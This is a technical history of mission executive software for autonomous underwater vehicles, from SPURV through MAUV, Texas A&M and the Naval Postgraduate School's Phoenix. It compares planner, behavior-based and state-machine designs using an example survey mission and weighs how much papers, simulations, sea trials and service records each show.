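# Mission Executives for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles: A History of Their Architectures

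## What a mission executive does, and why the sea makes it hard

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is an untethered robot submarine that runs without continuous input from an operator. Navies often call it an unmanned underwater vehicle, or UUV. Most AUVs are shaped like torpedoes, carry sonars and water sensors, and travel at about walking pace along a route chosen before launch. Oceanographers use them to map the seabed, energy companies to inspect pipelines, and navies to hunt for mines.

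The mission executive is the onboard software that starts, orders, monitors and ends the tasks of a mission, and decides when to abandon the mission. Since the 1980s engineers have built it in three main ways: as a planner that works out a sequence of actions from stated goals, as a set of behaviors that compete for control of the vehicle, and as a state machine or script written in advance. Forty years of papers, trials and losses help show which of these designs worked reliably at sea, though some are much stronger evidence than others.

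The mission executive is distinct from the navigation, guidance and control software beneath it. *A multi-platform Guidance, Navigation and Control system for the autosub family* (Fenucci, Fanelli and colleagues, 2024) describes this division for the vehicles of Britain's National Oceanography Centre. Navigation determines where the vehicle is, which way it points and how fast it moves. Guidance computes the position and speed it should have at each moment. Control works out the forces needed to achieve them, and from those the propeller speed and fin angles. The executive, which the paper also calls the helm, issues one task at a time. It might issue "run line 4 at 100 m"; guidance turns that into a heading for the next second, and control turns the heading into a rudder angle.

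Other groups divide the system differently. *Huxley*, which describes the control architecture on Bluefin Robotics' vehicles, puts navigation in the "executive layer". Groups also use terms differently. Fenucci and colleagues use "behaviour" for one task in a sequence, but the word more often means a software module that does a single job, such as holding depth, and runs alongside other modules.

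Ending a task takes more thought than starting one. On the Autosub vehicles each task has a goal (a straight track between two waypoints, a depth, a cruising speed) and a set of limits, including a timeout. The helm counts the task as complete when this condition holds:

> timeout expired, **or** (depth error ≤ depth tolerance **and** distance to waypoint ≤ acceptance radius)

A mission executive can move on to the next task when time runs out, even if a strong head current has kept the vehicle from reaching its waypoint. This stops it from pushing against the current until the battery is flat, but the vehicle then starts the next track out of place. In *Towards a Mission Control Language for AUVs* (2008), Palomeras, Ridao and colleagues instead treated a timeout as a failure and required the mission's author to write what follows. The Autosub helm also runs basic health checks at every time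 step to determine whether the mission can proceed. On most vehicles the last resort is an abort, an emergency action that ends the mission, usually by dropping a weight and rising to the surface.

### The constraints under water

The operator of a flying drone can take over by radio, but in seawater WiFi and ordinary radio fade out within a few centimeters, according to *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (Durrant, Meyers et al., 2025), which describes a group of inexpensive vehicles at Brigham Young University. Light can carry a lot of data, but often only for a few meters. Longer links therefore rely on sound. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Vishwakarma, Bedmutha et al., 2026) puts the range of acoustic links at up to 20 km, with low bandwidth and long delays. The Brigham Young vehicles exchange 30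 bytes every four seconds, and a single report of position and status takes up 28 of them.

The figures are worse for a network of vehicles. Benjamin, Schmidt and colleagues (2010), in *Nested Autonomy for Unmanned Marine Vehicles with MOOS-IvP*, allowed for about 100 bytes a minute between vehicles and a wait of 10 to 30 minutes before information passed between a vehicle and its operators. A vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s covers 900 m to 2.7 km in that time. They concluded that operators could direct such a network at most once an hour, and that any faster control had to happen on board. Short orders do get through, and *Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees* (2018) assumes that an operator can send new waypoints or trigger an alternative survey by sound. Giving a vehicle new goals during a mission is called retasking. In 2025, however, the Brigham Young fleet's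 only acoustic order was to abort.

Satellite positioning fails under water for the same reason radio does, so the vehicle uses dead reckoning. Many times a minute, it multiplies its velocity by the time elapsed and adds the result to its last estimated position. Any error in speed or heading carries over into later estimates. Modern vehicles measure their speed with a Doppler velocity log, a sonar that calculates speed from the frequency shift of its echoes, while the first Odyssey vehicles of the early 1990s counted propeller turns. If the error is 1 percent of the distance traveled, all in one direction, the vehicle is 54 m from its estimated position after an hour at 1.5 m/s, and 170 m from it after 17 km. *Instantaneous Planning, Control and Safety for Navigation in Unknown Underwater Spaces* (2026) lists expensive inertial sensors, beacons installed beforehand, and periodic trips to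 the surface for a GPS fix as remedies. The executive has to schedule those trips, and when it checks whether the vehicle has reached a waypoint, it can check only the estimated position.

A vehicle's energy is limited, and the amount left is uncertain. The battery of SPURV, an early vehicle from the University of Washington, had a nominal capacity of 200 ampere-hours. It delivered almost 130 when new and averaged about 100 over most of its service life (Widditsch, 1973, *SPURV*). A low-battery rule based on the nominal figure would have assumed about twice the charge the battery usually delivered. Endurance has grown from SPURV's five and a half hours to the deployments of more than a month for which the National Oceanography Centre designed its current control system, so a bad estimate can now do more harm before the mission ends.

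Nobody is at hand to repair a fault, and Fenucci and colleagues call full redundancy impractical on vehicles that have to stay affordable. Designers often make an AUV slightly buoyant instead, so that it floats to the surface if it stops working. This works in open water, but not under ice or when the vehicle has caught on something.

### One survey written three ways

In a simple example mission, a vehicle surveys eight parallel lines at a depth of 100 m. Each line is 2 km long and 200 m from the next, and takes about 22 minutes at 1.5 m/s. The vehicle must surface for a GPS fix every hour. If its charge drops below 25 percent, it must stop the survey, go to a recovery point and surface. Halfway along line 7, a weak battery cell pulls the charge below 25 percent.

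A symbolic planner starts from goals and from a model of what each action needs and changes. In the standard form, which *OceanPlan* (2024) also uses, a plan is a sequence of such actions leading from the initial state to the goal state. The mission's author writes something like this:

```
GOALS   surveyed(line 1) ... surveyed(line 8), at(recovery point)

ACTION  survey(L)
  needs    at(start of L), depth 100 m, last fix under 38 min ago,
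           predicted charge at end of L above 25%
  changes  surveyed(L), at(end of L), charge down 8%

ACTION  get_fix
  changes  at surface, time since fix = 0, charge down 1%
```

With similar entries for diving, turning and going home, the planner returns a timetable:

```
0:00  dive to 100 m              [4 min]
0:04  survey line 1              [22 min]
0:26  turn to line 2             [2 min]
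0:28  survey line 2              [22 min]
0:50  surface and get GPS fix    [6 min]
0:56  dive to start of line 3    [4 min]
```

and so on to the recovery point. Nobody told the planner to surface after every second line. That follows from the 38-minute condition, since a third line would run past the hour. The layout resembles a plan for an underwater inspection in *Explainable Planning* (2017), where each step has a start time and a duration.

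The timetable has no step for dealing with a weak battery cell. At 3:03, halfway along line 7, the model predicts a charge of about 42 percent, but the battery reads 25. If the executive checks an action's needs only before the action starts, the vehicle will finish the line before the executive responds. A better executive compares prediction with measurement throughout, stops the plan and calls the planner again from the present state. The vehicle can no longer survey all eight lines and keep the reserve. If the author made every line compulsory, the planner returns no plan, and other software has to bring the vehicle home. If the author marked the lines as desirable, the planner returns a short plan to go to the recovery point and surface. Line 7 counts as unsurveyed, because the model has no state for a partly surveyed line.

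That coarseness is deliberate, because planners need abstract models to stay fast. But the best plan in the model may be a poor one in the water, as Mohammadi Kashani, John and colleagues (2024) explain in *Risk-Averse Planning and Plan Assessment for Marine Robots*. In their simulated inspection of undersea tanks, the shortest route led through a narrow gap and took 293 seconds on average. A longer route averaged 294 seconds, with about a hundredth of the variance. A planner that minimized only length would choose the gap. Computing each plan took 0.15 seconds or less on a laptop, so for a mission this small the model is a bigger weakness than the search.

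The behavior-based version runs three modules at once, several times a second, without a timetable. A rule called arbitration turns their outputs into one command. Here the rule is a fixed order of priority, an arrangement known as layered control. Other arbitration rules blend the outputs.

```
1 (highest)  LowBattery   if charge < 25%: steer to recovery point, surface
2            GpsFix       if last fix > 55 min ago: climb, wait for fix
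3            FollowLines  steer along current line, 1.5 m/s, 100 m
```

When the charge falls below 25 percent, LowBattery starts issuing commands and the vehicle leaves the line within a second or so. FollowLines keeps computing headings, but they no longer reach the rudder. This response doesn't depend on a forecast, but interactions between behaviors can cause trouble. Battery voltage recovers when the load drops, so if the charge estimate is based on voltage and the vehicle slows down on its way home, the reading can rise above the threshold again. LowBattery then stops issuing commands, and FollowLines turns the vehicle back toward the survey. A latch that keeps LowBattery active once it has started prevents this, but someone has to foresee the problem. The hourly fix also interrupts line 3 about three minutes after the line starts, whereas the planner had scheduled it between lines.

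A state machine lists named states and the conditions for leaving each one:

```
DIVE   at 100 m              -> LINE
LINE   end of line 8         -> HOME
       end of any other line -> LINE (next)
       last fix > 55 min ago -> FIX
       charge < 25%          -> HOME
FIX    fix received          -> DIVE
       charge < 25%          -> HOME
HOME   at recovery point     -> surface, end mission
```

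If the battery condition becomes true halfway along line 7, the vehicle switches from LINE to HOME. An operator can trace that path before launch. But DIVE has no low-battery exit, so if the charge runs low during a dive, the vehicle continues down to 100 m and enters LINE before it switches to HOME. A vehicle with too little ballast to reach 100 m would stay in DIVE until its battery died. Working systems put a timeout on nearly everything because of omissions like this. A scripted mission, the simplest relative of the state machine, runs its steps in one fixed order and keeps the battery rule outside the list, among the health checks. Behavior trees, a later relative, re-evaluate a tree of tasks and conditions at a fixed rate.

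If the author has made no mistake, all three vehicles reach the recovery point. They differ in how much an operator can know beforehand about their response. The state machine's response is written out in advance. The behaviors' response depends on which modules are active together, and the planner does not make its second plan until the trouble starts, but it can rearrange the mission around a problem that nobody wrote a rule for. Benjamin and colleagues observe that cautious operators of land and air vehicles keep a person at the controls, while cautious operators of underwater vehicles script the mission to be as predictable as possible.

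Many real systems mix the styles. A hybrid architecture, for instance, puts a planning layer on top, a sequencing layer in the middle and a reactive layer at the bottom.

### From SPURV to the 2020s

SPURV, the Self-Propelled Underwater Research Vehicle, is usually considered the first AUV, but its usual date of 1957 is doubtful. Wernli, of the US Navy's Space and Naval Warfare Systems Center, puts the start of AUV development in the early 1960s. Widditsch, writing for the University of Washington laboratory that built SPURV, reported in October 1973 that it had been under development for about ten years and in regular use at sea for six. Perhaps the idea dates from 1957 and the vehicle came later.

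SPURV had no mission software. Its main control element was a timer with three cams, which set the length of the run and of the return to the surface. A separate programmer unit steered the vehicle through a survey much like the one above, over an area 2 miles by 2 miles with lines 0.2 miles apart. It measured each leg by counting pulses from the speed sensor and turned the vehicle 90 degrees at the end of the leg. The crew had 16 acoustic command codes, one of them spare, and the vehicle acted on a new command only after receiving the same code twice.

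The relays responded to lost contact in stages. If no tracking pulse arrived for three minutes, the motor stopped. After another 14 minutes of silence, it restarted with the elevators set to climb. If the nose had not pitched up by 30 degrees within the next minute, the motor stopped for good and the vehicle floated up at about 0.33 m/s. An ascent from its maximum depth of 3,600 m would take three hours. A low battery set a flag in the vehicle's acoustic reply to the ship, where the crew could act on it.

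The same laboratory sent another vehicle, UARS, beneath Fletcher's Ice Island in the Arctic in spring 1972, according to Marine Technology News' *AUVs Under Ice*. Wernli's list of other early vehicles includes SKAT in the Soviet Union, OSR-V in Japan, Epaulard in France, EAVE East at the University of New Hampshire, and the US Navy's EAVE West, RUMIC and UFSS.

Britain's Autosub program dates from the 1980s. According to the National Oceanography Centre's *Autosub development*, it was first meant to detect Soviet submarines in places like the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the Faroes, and it turned to civilian science when the Cold War ended. Autosub-1 was first tested in the mid-1990s. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed Odyssey in 1991 and 1992 and had tested it off New England and Antarctica by early 1993, according to MIT Sea Grant's *A History of the Odyssey-class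 of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution designed REMUS, which later became a commercial product. Bluefin Robotics opened in 1997 to commercialize MIT's work, which Marine Technology News' *Unmanned Vehicles* (2019) describes as the start of commercial manufacture. The same article lists Hugin, built by Kongsberg of Norway, among the leading commercial vehicles.

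Autosub 3 explored beneath Antarctica's Pine Island Glacier in 2009. In 2019 the US Navy ordered five Orca vehicles, its first uncrewed submarines with combat capability. By 2024 the National Oceanography Centre was operating six Autosub Long Range vehicles, the deep-diving Autosub5 and a hovering prototype. The basic Brigham Young vehicle, by contrast, cost less than $3,000 in 2025.

### What each kind of evidence can show

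A design paper describes the system its authors meant to build. It can specify modules and messages exactly even if the software never ran on a vehicle, or ran only in part. Design papers are the best source for a history of ideas but the weakest evidence of whether an executive works at sea.

Tests in simulators and tanks come next. They catch errors in logic, and engineers can easily repeat them hundreds of times, but they cover only the difficulties that somebody thought to include. In the tank-inspection study by Mohammadi Kashani and colleagues, the simulator drew conditions such as currents and visibility at random from ranges that people had set. The result supports their method of comparing plans, but it does not measure how often a real vehicle would hit a tank.

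A sea trial shows that the software can run on a real vehicle in real water, because it did so at least once, usually with its designers on the support boat and in weather they accepted. The details of the trials matter more than their number. Durrant and colleagues report over twenty field operations in Utah lakes and reservoirs, but they ran them to tune the controllers, check the navigation and exchange acoustic messages. The dive they plot went to 0.7 m. Benjamin and colleagues report several thousand hours of simulation and several hundred hours in the water for their software. Those totals show wide use, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of missions that went wrong.

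Service records come closest to measuring reliability, because operators run these missions to collect data, not to demonstrate the vehicle. But even a clean record is limited evidence. If *n* similar and independent missions all end with the vehicle safely back, the highest loss rate *p* compatible with that record at 95 percent confidence solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. That rate is 14 percent per mission after 20 missions, 3 percent after 100, and 1 percent after about 300. It applies only to the kind of missions attempted, so a hundred surveys over a flat, shallow seabed are a poor guide to the first one under an ice shelf. A design with no service record has not necessarily failed, since perhaps nobody trusted it with an expensive vehicle.

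An inquiry into a loss explains how a particular failure came about. It can reveal a fault, such as a missing exit or a badly chosen timeout, that years of successful missions did not. But it cannot show how common the fault is, and if the vehicle is not recovered, its logs are usually lost too. Expert judgment helps when there are too few missions for useful statistics. It deserves less weight than a service record, and it is most useful when the experts give numerical estimates that later missions can test.

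## Design papers and surveys of the 1980s and 1990s

In 1987 three American projects were building mission executives for naval AUVs, all of which relied on planning. The National Bureau of Standards and the University of New Hampshire were preparing a pair of cooperating vehicles. Texas A&M University began work on a controller for a long-range vehicle that January, and the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, started a program the same year. Their papers describe in detail how the software should make decisions but report far less about how well it did so in the water.

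### The MAUV project

Multiple Autonomous Undersea Vehicles (MAUV) was a project of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. *System Description and Design Architecture for Multiple Autonomous Undersea Vehicles* (Albus 1988), written by the project's manager, is the fullest account of it and covers both the finished work and the plans. Two vehicles were to cooperate in mapping minefields and hunting submarines, with demonstrations in Lake Winnipesaukee, New Hampshire. The University of New Hampshire built the vehicles to a second-generation EAVE East design, with thrusters for moving in any direction and a five-beam sonar for avoiding obstacles.

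The National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology in August 1988, wrote the first version of its Real-time Control System for a robot arm and the second for its Automated Manufacturing Research Facility. MAUV used the third version, RCS-3. The manufacturing origin is still visible in the undersea document, whose worked example of a plan, a gripper fetching an object, comes from a 1982 paper on manufacturing robots.

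RCS-3 had three columns of software, each six levels high. The sensory processing column filtered readings and combined them over space and time into features, objects and events. The world modeling column kept a database with the system's best estimate of its surroundings, and used it to predict what the sensors should pick up next and what would happen if the vehicle took a given action. The task decomposition column broke goals into smaller goals. Data moved freely between the columns, but commands ran only down the task decomposition column, where each module received commands from exactly one module above it.

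An order to map a harbor would have passed down the levels roughly like this:

```
6  Mission         list of objectives     -> group tasks, with priorities
5  Group           "search the harbor"    -> vehicle 1 searches, 2 relays
4  Vehicle task    "enter harbor"         -> moves for pilot, sonar, messages
3  Elemental move  "follow bottom to X"   -> string of poses clear of obstacles
2  Primitive       next pose              -> smooth path, speeds, accelerations
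1  Servo           speed and direction    -> power to each thruster
```

The higher levels worked more slowly and looked further ahead. The vehicle-task level was to replan the next ten minutes about once a minute, while the elemental-move level sampled its feedback every 0.6 seconds. An elemental move also had a completion condition. The command to follow the bottom specified the goal's coordinates, a bearing, a height above the seabed, an average speed, and how close to the goal the vehicle had to come, a distance much like the acceptance radius on the Autosub vehicles.

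Planners and state machines were not rivals in this design. At each level a planner produced a graph, in which the nodes were actions and the edges were events that ended one action and started another. The graph translated directly into a table, and a state machine called the executor carried it out line by line. Part of the gripper's table, with the labels simplified, looks like this:

```
REACH   object still out of range  -> REACH
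        object within range        -> GRASP
        object not visible         -> SEARCH
SEARCH  object in sight            -> REACH
        search failed              -> WAIT, report failure
```

Albus proposed attaching exits for error conditions to every node unless the plan's author ruled them out, and adding counters to detect loops and trigger timeouts. Default exits would have given the DIVE state in the earlier survey example the low-battery exit it lacked.

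The planner could pick a prepared plan from a library, adapt one, or search for a new one. When searching against an enemy, it assumed that the opponent would always make the reply worst for the vehicle. Against nature it weighed each outcome by its probability and chose the action with the highest expected score:

> expected score of an action = Σ (probability of outcome × value of outcome)

The values covered the mission's goals, the vehicle's survival and the risk of being heard. For instance, the communications planner was to send a message only if the information was worth more than the risk of breaking silence.

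This machinery might seldom have been needed. Albus conceded that the vehicle would behave intelligently without any planning under way if the plans written before launch had a branch for every situation and a routine for every emergency. He considered combat too unpredictable for that, so RCS-3's planners were to check periodically whether the current plan still had the best score. His objection is weaker for a seabed survey, where the vehicle has no opponent and an engineer can list most of the likely problems in advance.

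Cooperation was the harder problem. Each vehicle carried the entire control hierarchy and its own copy of the world model. As long as the two models matched, both vehicles would compute the same orders and could coordinate without communicating. But once one vehicle detected something the other had missed, the models diverged, and keeping them identical took more bandwidth than the vehicles were likely to have. Sending the whole vehicle-level map of 256 by 256 cells, at one byte per cell, would take 29 minutes at 300 bits per second, the upper rate the project assumed for acoustic links in its planned simulations. Albus expected that sending commands would usually be more practical.

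The team wrote code for all six levels. It integrated the lowest three and tested them on the vehicles in Lake Winnipesaukee, and it ran the top level in simulation. The lowest three levels turned a commanded move into a safe path and drove the thrusters, while levels 4 to 6 decided which move to make. The lake tests therefore provide evidence about guidance and control, but little about the mission executive. The acoustic link between the vehicles was still unfinished, and neither cooperative scenario had taken place. Albus's summary of progress lists software, computers and vehicles, but no success rates.

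DARPA ended MAUV in December 1987 because it had no money for the project in the 1988 fiscal year. The project had cost $4.0 million, including $2.3 million in its last full year. DARPA asked the team to pass the technology to other projects, and the Army had already chosen RCS-3 for a group of semi-autonomous land vehicles. By this account, no failure in the water led to the cancellation, so it isn't evidence against hierarchical planning. However, the full design never had a trial that could have supported it.

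### Texas A&M and other knowledge-based designs

Knowledge-based software stores an expert's knowledge, often as if-then rules, separately from the program that applies it. The Texas A&M team used such rules to manage the mission and diagnose faults, and conventional algorithms for lower-level control. McClaran, Nelson and colleagues (1996) write in *Development and validation of the Texas A&M University autonomous underwater vehicle controller* that many of the technical requirements, including fault tolerance, came from the US Navy's mission objectives.

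The Texas A&M controller was to plan and replan missions, manage energy, avoid collisions, evade threats, diagnose failures on the vehicle and recover from faults in its own computers. *Architecture of the Texas A&M Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Controller* (Barnett, McClaran and colleagues, 1996) describes a first version divided into 18 loosely coupled processes, designed for a network of 16 processors with redundant communication paths. This redundancy protects against a broken link or processor, but not against a bad rule, which would produce the same error on any processor.

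The team first tested the Texas A&M controller on a simulated generic vehicle with 21 subsystems, and later tested a six-processor version on a real vehicle, the Large Diameter UUV. The controller therefore got further than MAUV's upper levels, which ran only in simulation. But a test aboard a vehicle does not show how often the controller's rules would lead to a good decision when something went wrong.

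The Naval Postgraduate School did the computationally demanding planning for its vehicle ashore. *Research on Autonomous Underwater Vehicles at the Naval Postgraduate School* (Healey, McGhee and colleagues, 1992) describes the Mission Planning Expert System, which ran on a Symbolics workstation, a computer built for the artificial intelligence language Lisp. An operator entered the type of mission, its location and how far ahead to plan. Three sets of rules helped to choose among three search methods, and the chosen method computed a route around charted hazards, producing a list of waypoints with instructions for the work at each target. A laptop transferred the list to the vehicle, whose main computer had 2 megabytes of memory.

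This made the plan easier to check. The school's workflow included simulating each mission before approval, and Healey and colleagues thought any control structure would need that ability for the predictable parts of a mission. They left the unpredictable parts to less advanced onboard software. The vehicle could turn away from the end wall of the school's swimming pool when its sonar measured less than 25 feet, but the module for general obstacle avoidance was not yet fully defined. Software for replanning after an equipment failure was also still to come.

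Lee and Wilkinson (1992), in *A Mission Executor for an Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, described an onboard part of the same program. They were building it with CLIPS, a tool for writing rule-based expert systems, and wanted it to encode a submarine captain's knowledge. A captain is an appealing model for an executive because both have to decide when to abandon a mission, but a captain can also draw on experience that nobody thought to write down as a rule.

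Healey and colleagues wrote in their 1992 review of the field that there were as many control structures "as there are investigators". New Hampshire's EAVE III ran the Bureau's RCS-3, along with C programs at the lower levels and Lisp at the upper ones. MIT had adopted layered control and had recently added states to coordinate the behaviors. Florida Atlantic University did not commit to one style. *A pragmatic software architecture for UUVs* (Smith, Flanigan and colleagues, 1996) describes shared memory, a data logger, several kinds of arbiter and managers for scheduling. Engineers could use these to build either a behavioral or a hierarchical controller for the university's Ocean Voyager II and Ocean Explorer vehicles.

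### The surveys and the case for hybrids

In *Control Architectures for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (1997), Valavanis and colleagues surveyed 25 vehicles and 11 control systems, and sorted architectures into four types: hierarchical, heterarchical, subsumption and hybrid. A hierarchy passes commands down through levels. In a heterarchy, modules work side by side with no higher level controlling them. Layered control derives from subsumption, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks devised.

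Three years later, Ridao, Yuh and colleagues (2000), in *On AUV Control Architecture*, reduced the scheme to three types by treating heterarchies and subsumption together as reactive designs. They assigned these strengths and weaknesses:

| Type | Strength | Weakness | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative: plans from a model of the world | Can reason and predict | Slow to respond when surroundings change quickly | Texas A&M's controller, OTTER |
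| Reactive: behaviors respond directly to what the sensors detect | Suits changing surroundings | One behavior can pull the vehicle away from another's goal, so its actions are sometimes unpredictable | Sea Squirt, Eric, Oberon |
| Hybrid: planning above, reaction below | Combines the advantages of the other two | None listed | The Naval Postgraduate School's Rational Behavior Model, ODIN |

The empty entry for hybrids matters because joining a planner to a set of behaviors creates its own problems. The designer has to decide when the behaviors may overrule the plan and how the planner learns that they have. For example, if a vehicle uses up its spare time swerving around an obstacle, somebody has to decide whether there is still time for the next survey line. Ridao and colleagues said only that hybrids minimize the limitations of the other types.

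They also observed that many recent designs were converging on reusable modules, linked to make the vehicle both predictable and quick to react. The designs listed in the survey support this as a description of what engineers were proposing. The convergence would be stronger evidence of merit if it had followed comparisons of results at sea, but they judged the types by their structure and gave no measured response times or mission success rates.

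The categories are also less distinct than they appear in the table. Albus had already described RCS-3 as both hierarchical and heterarchical, because commands moved vertically while much larger amounts of data moved sideways between sensing, modeling and planning. Ridao and colleagues described their own hybrid in almost the same words, but used "heterarchical" for modules that ran in parallel and jointly steered the vehicle. A count of the systems in each category would therefore depend on the definitions used.

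Each survey also introduced a new architecture by its own authors. Valavanis and colleagues proposed a two-layer design in which a master controller passed control among independent modules. In the later survey, Ridao and colleagues classed this design as a hybrid and presented another hybrid, for a vehicle under construction at the University of Hawaii. Both groups knew the practical problems well, but they were not neutral judges of which type of architecture was best.

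### SAUVIM

The Hawaii vehicle was SAUVIM, the Semi-Autonomous Underwater Vehicle for Intervention Missions. The US Navy funded it to do physical work underwater with a robotic arm. It weighed about 6 tons in air and was designed for depths of up to 6,000 m. Its controller had layers called planning, control and execution, but these names can be misleading. The execution layer was the interface to sensors and motors, the control layer handled low-level control of the vehicle and arm, and the planning layer contained all the decision-making, including the reactive modules.

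At the top, a supervisor split the operator's mission into sub-goals such as searching, docking or surveying. Each sub-goal had its own task supervisor, which switched task modules on and off and gave each one a weight *w*. When several modules requested a velocity *v*, the controller took their weighted average:

> commanded velocity = Σ *wᵢvᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

During a survey mission, a navigation module first computed the route and a module called Transit drove the vehicle along it. If the sonar detected something ahead, the task supervisor switched on Repulsion, which pushed the vehicle away, and the average of their commands took the vehicle around the obstacle unless the commands cancelled out. For example, if Transit commanded 0.5 m/s forward and Repulsion commanded 0.5 m/s backward, with equal weights, the average would be zero and the vehicle would remain stopped in front of the obstacle.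 When the commanded speed fell to zero, the supervisor switched on another module, Stroll, which made the vehicle wander until it was free.

The vehicle also needed some protection from false echoes. It divided its surroundings into squares of about 2 by 2 m and counted the sonar readings in each. A square with enough readings became a fixed obstacle on the map. Otherwise its count fell over time, and the square disappeared from the map when the count reached zero.

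Ridao and colleagues tested this design in four simulated experiments, using the dynamics of ODIN, another Hawaii vehicle, in a virtual copy of the university's swimming pool. With only Repulsion active and a 5 m avoidance distance, the vehicle started 2.5 m from two walls, moved until it was 5 m from both, and stopped. With only Transit active, it followed a route through open water. With Repulsion and Stroll active, it wandered without coming closer than 5 m to those walls. The last experiment combined the modules in a survey among obstacles. Tests in the real pool were due in the summer of 2000.

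These results show that the modules could work together in a known pool with simulated sonar. The survey favored hybrids, but its simulation covered only the reactive half of one, so it didn't test the main argument for a hybrid, that a planner can rescue the vehicle when reactions fail. The authors acknowledged that some obstacles would defeat any set of local reactions, or make the vehicle take far too long, and that the task supervisor would then have to plan a new path. They left the results of combining planning and reaction for a later paper.

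No one in these papers compared deliberative, reactive and hybrid executives by running the same mission with each on one vehicle. The case for hybrids was a sensible engineering argument that a planner is slow, a set of behaviors is hard to predict, and a vehicle needs both speed and predictability. No one measured how much either weakness mattered at sea. In *Huxley*, Bluefin Robotics later presented the controller it had begun developing in 2003. The paper credited many of the published architectures with influencing the field, but noted that the vast majority had never run on commercial production systems and that few had been demonstrated on underwater robots at all. Bluefin had reason to stress the contrast because it was introducing its own product, but MAUV's untested upper levels and SAUVIM's virtual pool both fit the description.

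## Tests in tanks and simulators

Between 1992 and 1996, researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School turned a three-level design, the Rational Behavior Model, into software that controlled a vehicle called Phoenix in a test tank. They also built a simulated ocean for the software to run in, and published mission code, a mission log and a frank account of their troubles in open water. These records are detailed enough to check which problems the tests caught and which they missed.

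### The Rational Behavior Model

Kwak, McGhee and Bihari (1992) wrote in *Rational Behavior Model* that they knew of no way to prove that even a moderately complex robot would behave correctly, and no general method of testing that would give people high confidence in it. They therefore put the robot's rules of conduct in one place, at the top of the software, in a form that people could read and judge. They tried this on a simulated six-legged walking machine and had begun to apply it to the School's small submarine.

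Kwak and colleagues wrote the rules in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states rules and facts and the interpreter searches for a way to make a given goal true. The interpreter tries the rules in a fixed order, and the team used that order to keep behaviors that need the same thrusters or fins from running at the same time. Layered control lets such conflicts arise and then resolves them. It responds faster, but the team thought it was too hard to see how a set of quick reactions would achieve the mission's goal.

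The three levels correspond to the chain of command on a submarine:

| Level | Counterpart on a submarine | Work | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Commanding officer | Chooses the next phase of the mission | Prolog, or CLIPS in one version |
| Tactical | Officer of the deck and watch officers | Turns a phase into commands, interprets sonar, judges whether a task is finished | Lisp, C++ or Ada in early versions, C on Phoenix |
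| Execution | Crew at the controls | Reads the sensors and drives the motors and fins | Pascal or C in early versions, C on Phoenix |

Many of the students who worked on Phoenix were naval officers, and *The Phoenix Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* reports that the analogy let them apply what they already knew about who decides what on a ship. The analogy also kept the top level, called the strategic level, simple. Just as a captain doesn't steer the ship, the strategic level does no arithmetic and stores only the current phase of the mission. It chooses the next phase from true-or-false answers supplied by the level below.

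For *The Rational Behavior Model*, Byrnes (1993) wrote the top level twice, in Prolog, which reasons backward from a goal to the actions that would achieve it, and in CLIPS, which reasons forward from known facts. The middle level was in Ada. Byrnes wanted a mission specialist to be able to change the mission in the field without reprogramming the lower levels, and reported that the design made the programs concise and easier to maintain. All the software ran on workstations, with a simulated vehicle.

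### One mission in the test tank

Phoenix was 2.2 m long and weighed 176 kg. Besides its propellers and fins, it had four thrusters in tunnels through the hull, so it could hover and turn on the spot. Marco (1996), in *Autonomous Control of Underwater Vehicles and Local Area Maneuvering*, ran all three software levels together on this vehicle for the first time, controlling its thrusters in a tank. The execution level ran on a computer inside the hull. For most of the experiments, the vehicle did not carry its own executive, because the upper two levels ran on a portable workstation connected by a cable.

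Marco's example mission had three phases. The vehicle switched on its systems, dived to 2.5 feet (0.76 m) while turning to a set heading, and then swept its sonar around the tank. Translated from Prolog, the second phase looks like this:

```
PHASE 2  first   read set points, submerge, rotate, start timer
         repeat  depth and heading reached -> PHASE 3
                 time limit passed         -> surface, abort mission
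                 system problem            -> surface, abort mission
```

The interpreter went through the three conditions again and again until one was true. Turning "submerge" into motion took four steps:

1. Prolog called a C function at the tactical level.
2. The function looked up the depth and pitch for this phase, sent them to the vehicle's computer with the word SUBMERGE, and returned "true".
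3. The vehicle's computer, which checked for messages ten times a second, read the command and switched on its depth and pitch controller.
4. The controller adjusted the vertical thrusters, and went on doing so until another command replaced this one.

The "true" in step 2 meant only that the command had gone out. To find out whether the dive had worked, Prolog called a second function, which requested the vehicle's depth data and compared them with a threshold. A small depth error was not enough, because a vehicle that is sinking too fast also passes through the right depth. Marco's test added the rate at which the error was changing:

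> κ = *w*₁ × |depth error| + *w*₂ × |rate of change of depth error|

The software smoothed κ to reduce sensor noise and counted the dive as complete when the result fell below 0.1 feet. The Autosub vehicles' condition for completing a dive has no rate term. Phoenix was also stricter about timeouts, which ended the whole mission.

In the tank, Phoenix finished its dive phase at 2.40 feet, 3 cm short of its target and almost still, with its heading about 2 degrees off. The sonar then recorded the tank walls and a cylindrical object, and the mission finished normally. Marco chose this mission for its simplicity and wrote that more complex ones had also succeeded.

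The log records a healthy mission that came close to an abort. The sonar sweep and the time limit for its phase were both 60 seconds. The phase apparently ended well because the sweep timer started just before the phase timer and the interpreter checked for a finished sweep before it checked for a timeout. If the sweep had been slightly longer, the mission would have aborted and a fault-free vehicle would have surfaced.

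Marco argued that a mission could never get stuck, since every phase could end in completion, a timeout or an abort, but the code did not guarantee this. After a timeout, the phase ended only when the vehicle reached the surface, and there was no time limit on that wait. Phoenix was neutrally buoyant, so it needed working propulsion to climb, yet thruster failure was one of the problems meant to trigger the climb. The depth check also made Prolog wait for a reply from the vehicle's computer, and if the reply never came, Prolog would not go on to check the time limit.

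Neither gap was dangerous in a tank 2 m deep. The execution level could also independently order the vehicle to surface if the battery ran low or a leak detector tripped. The later software described by Brutzman and colleagues added an abort for lost contact with the strategic level.

### The simulated ocean and the harbor

Phoenix spent long periods out of the water. It got its name after a flood in February 1993 forced the team to rebuild the interior. In 1994, hydrogen from its lead-acid batteries exploded and put it out of action for more than a year. The team therefore developed much of the software in the simulator, which they called a virtual world.

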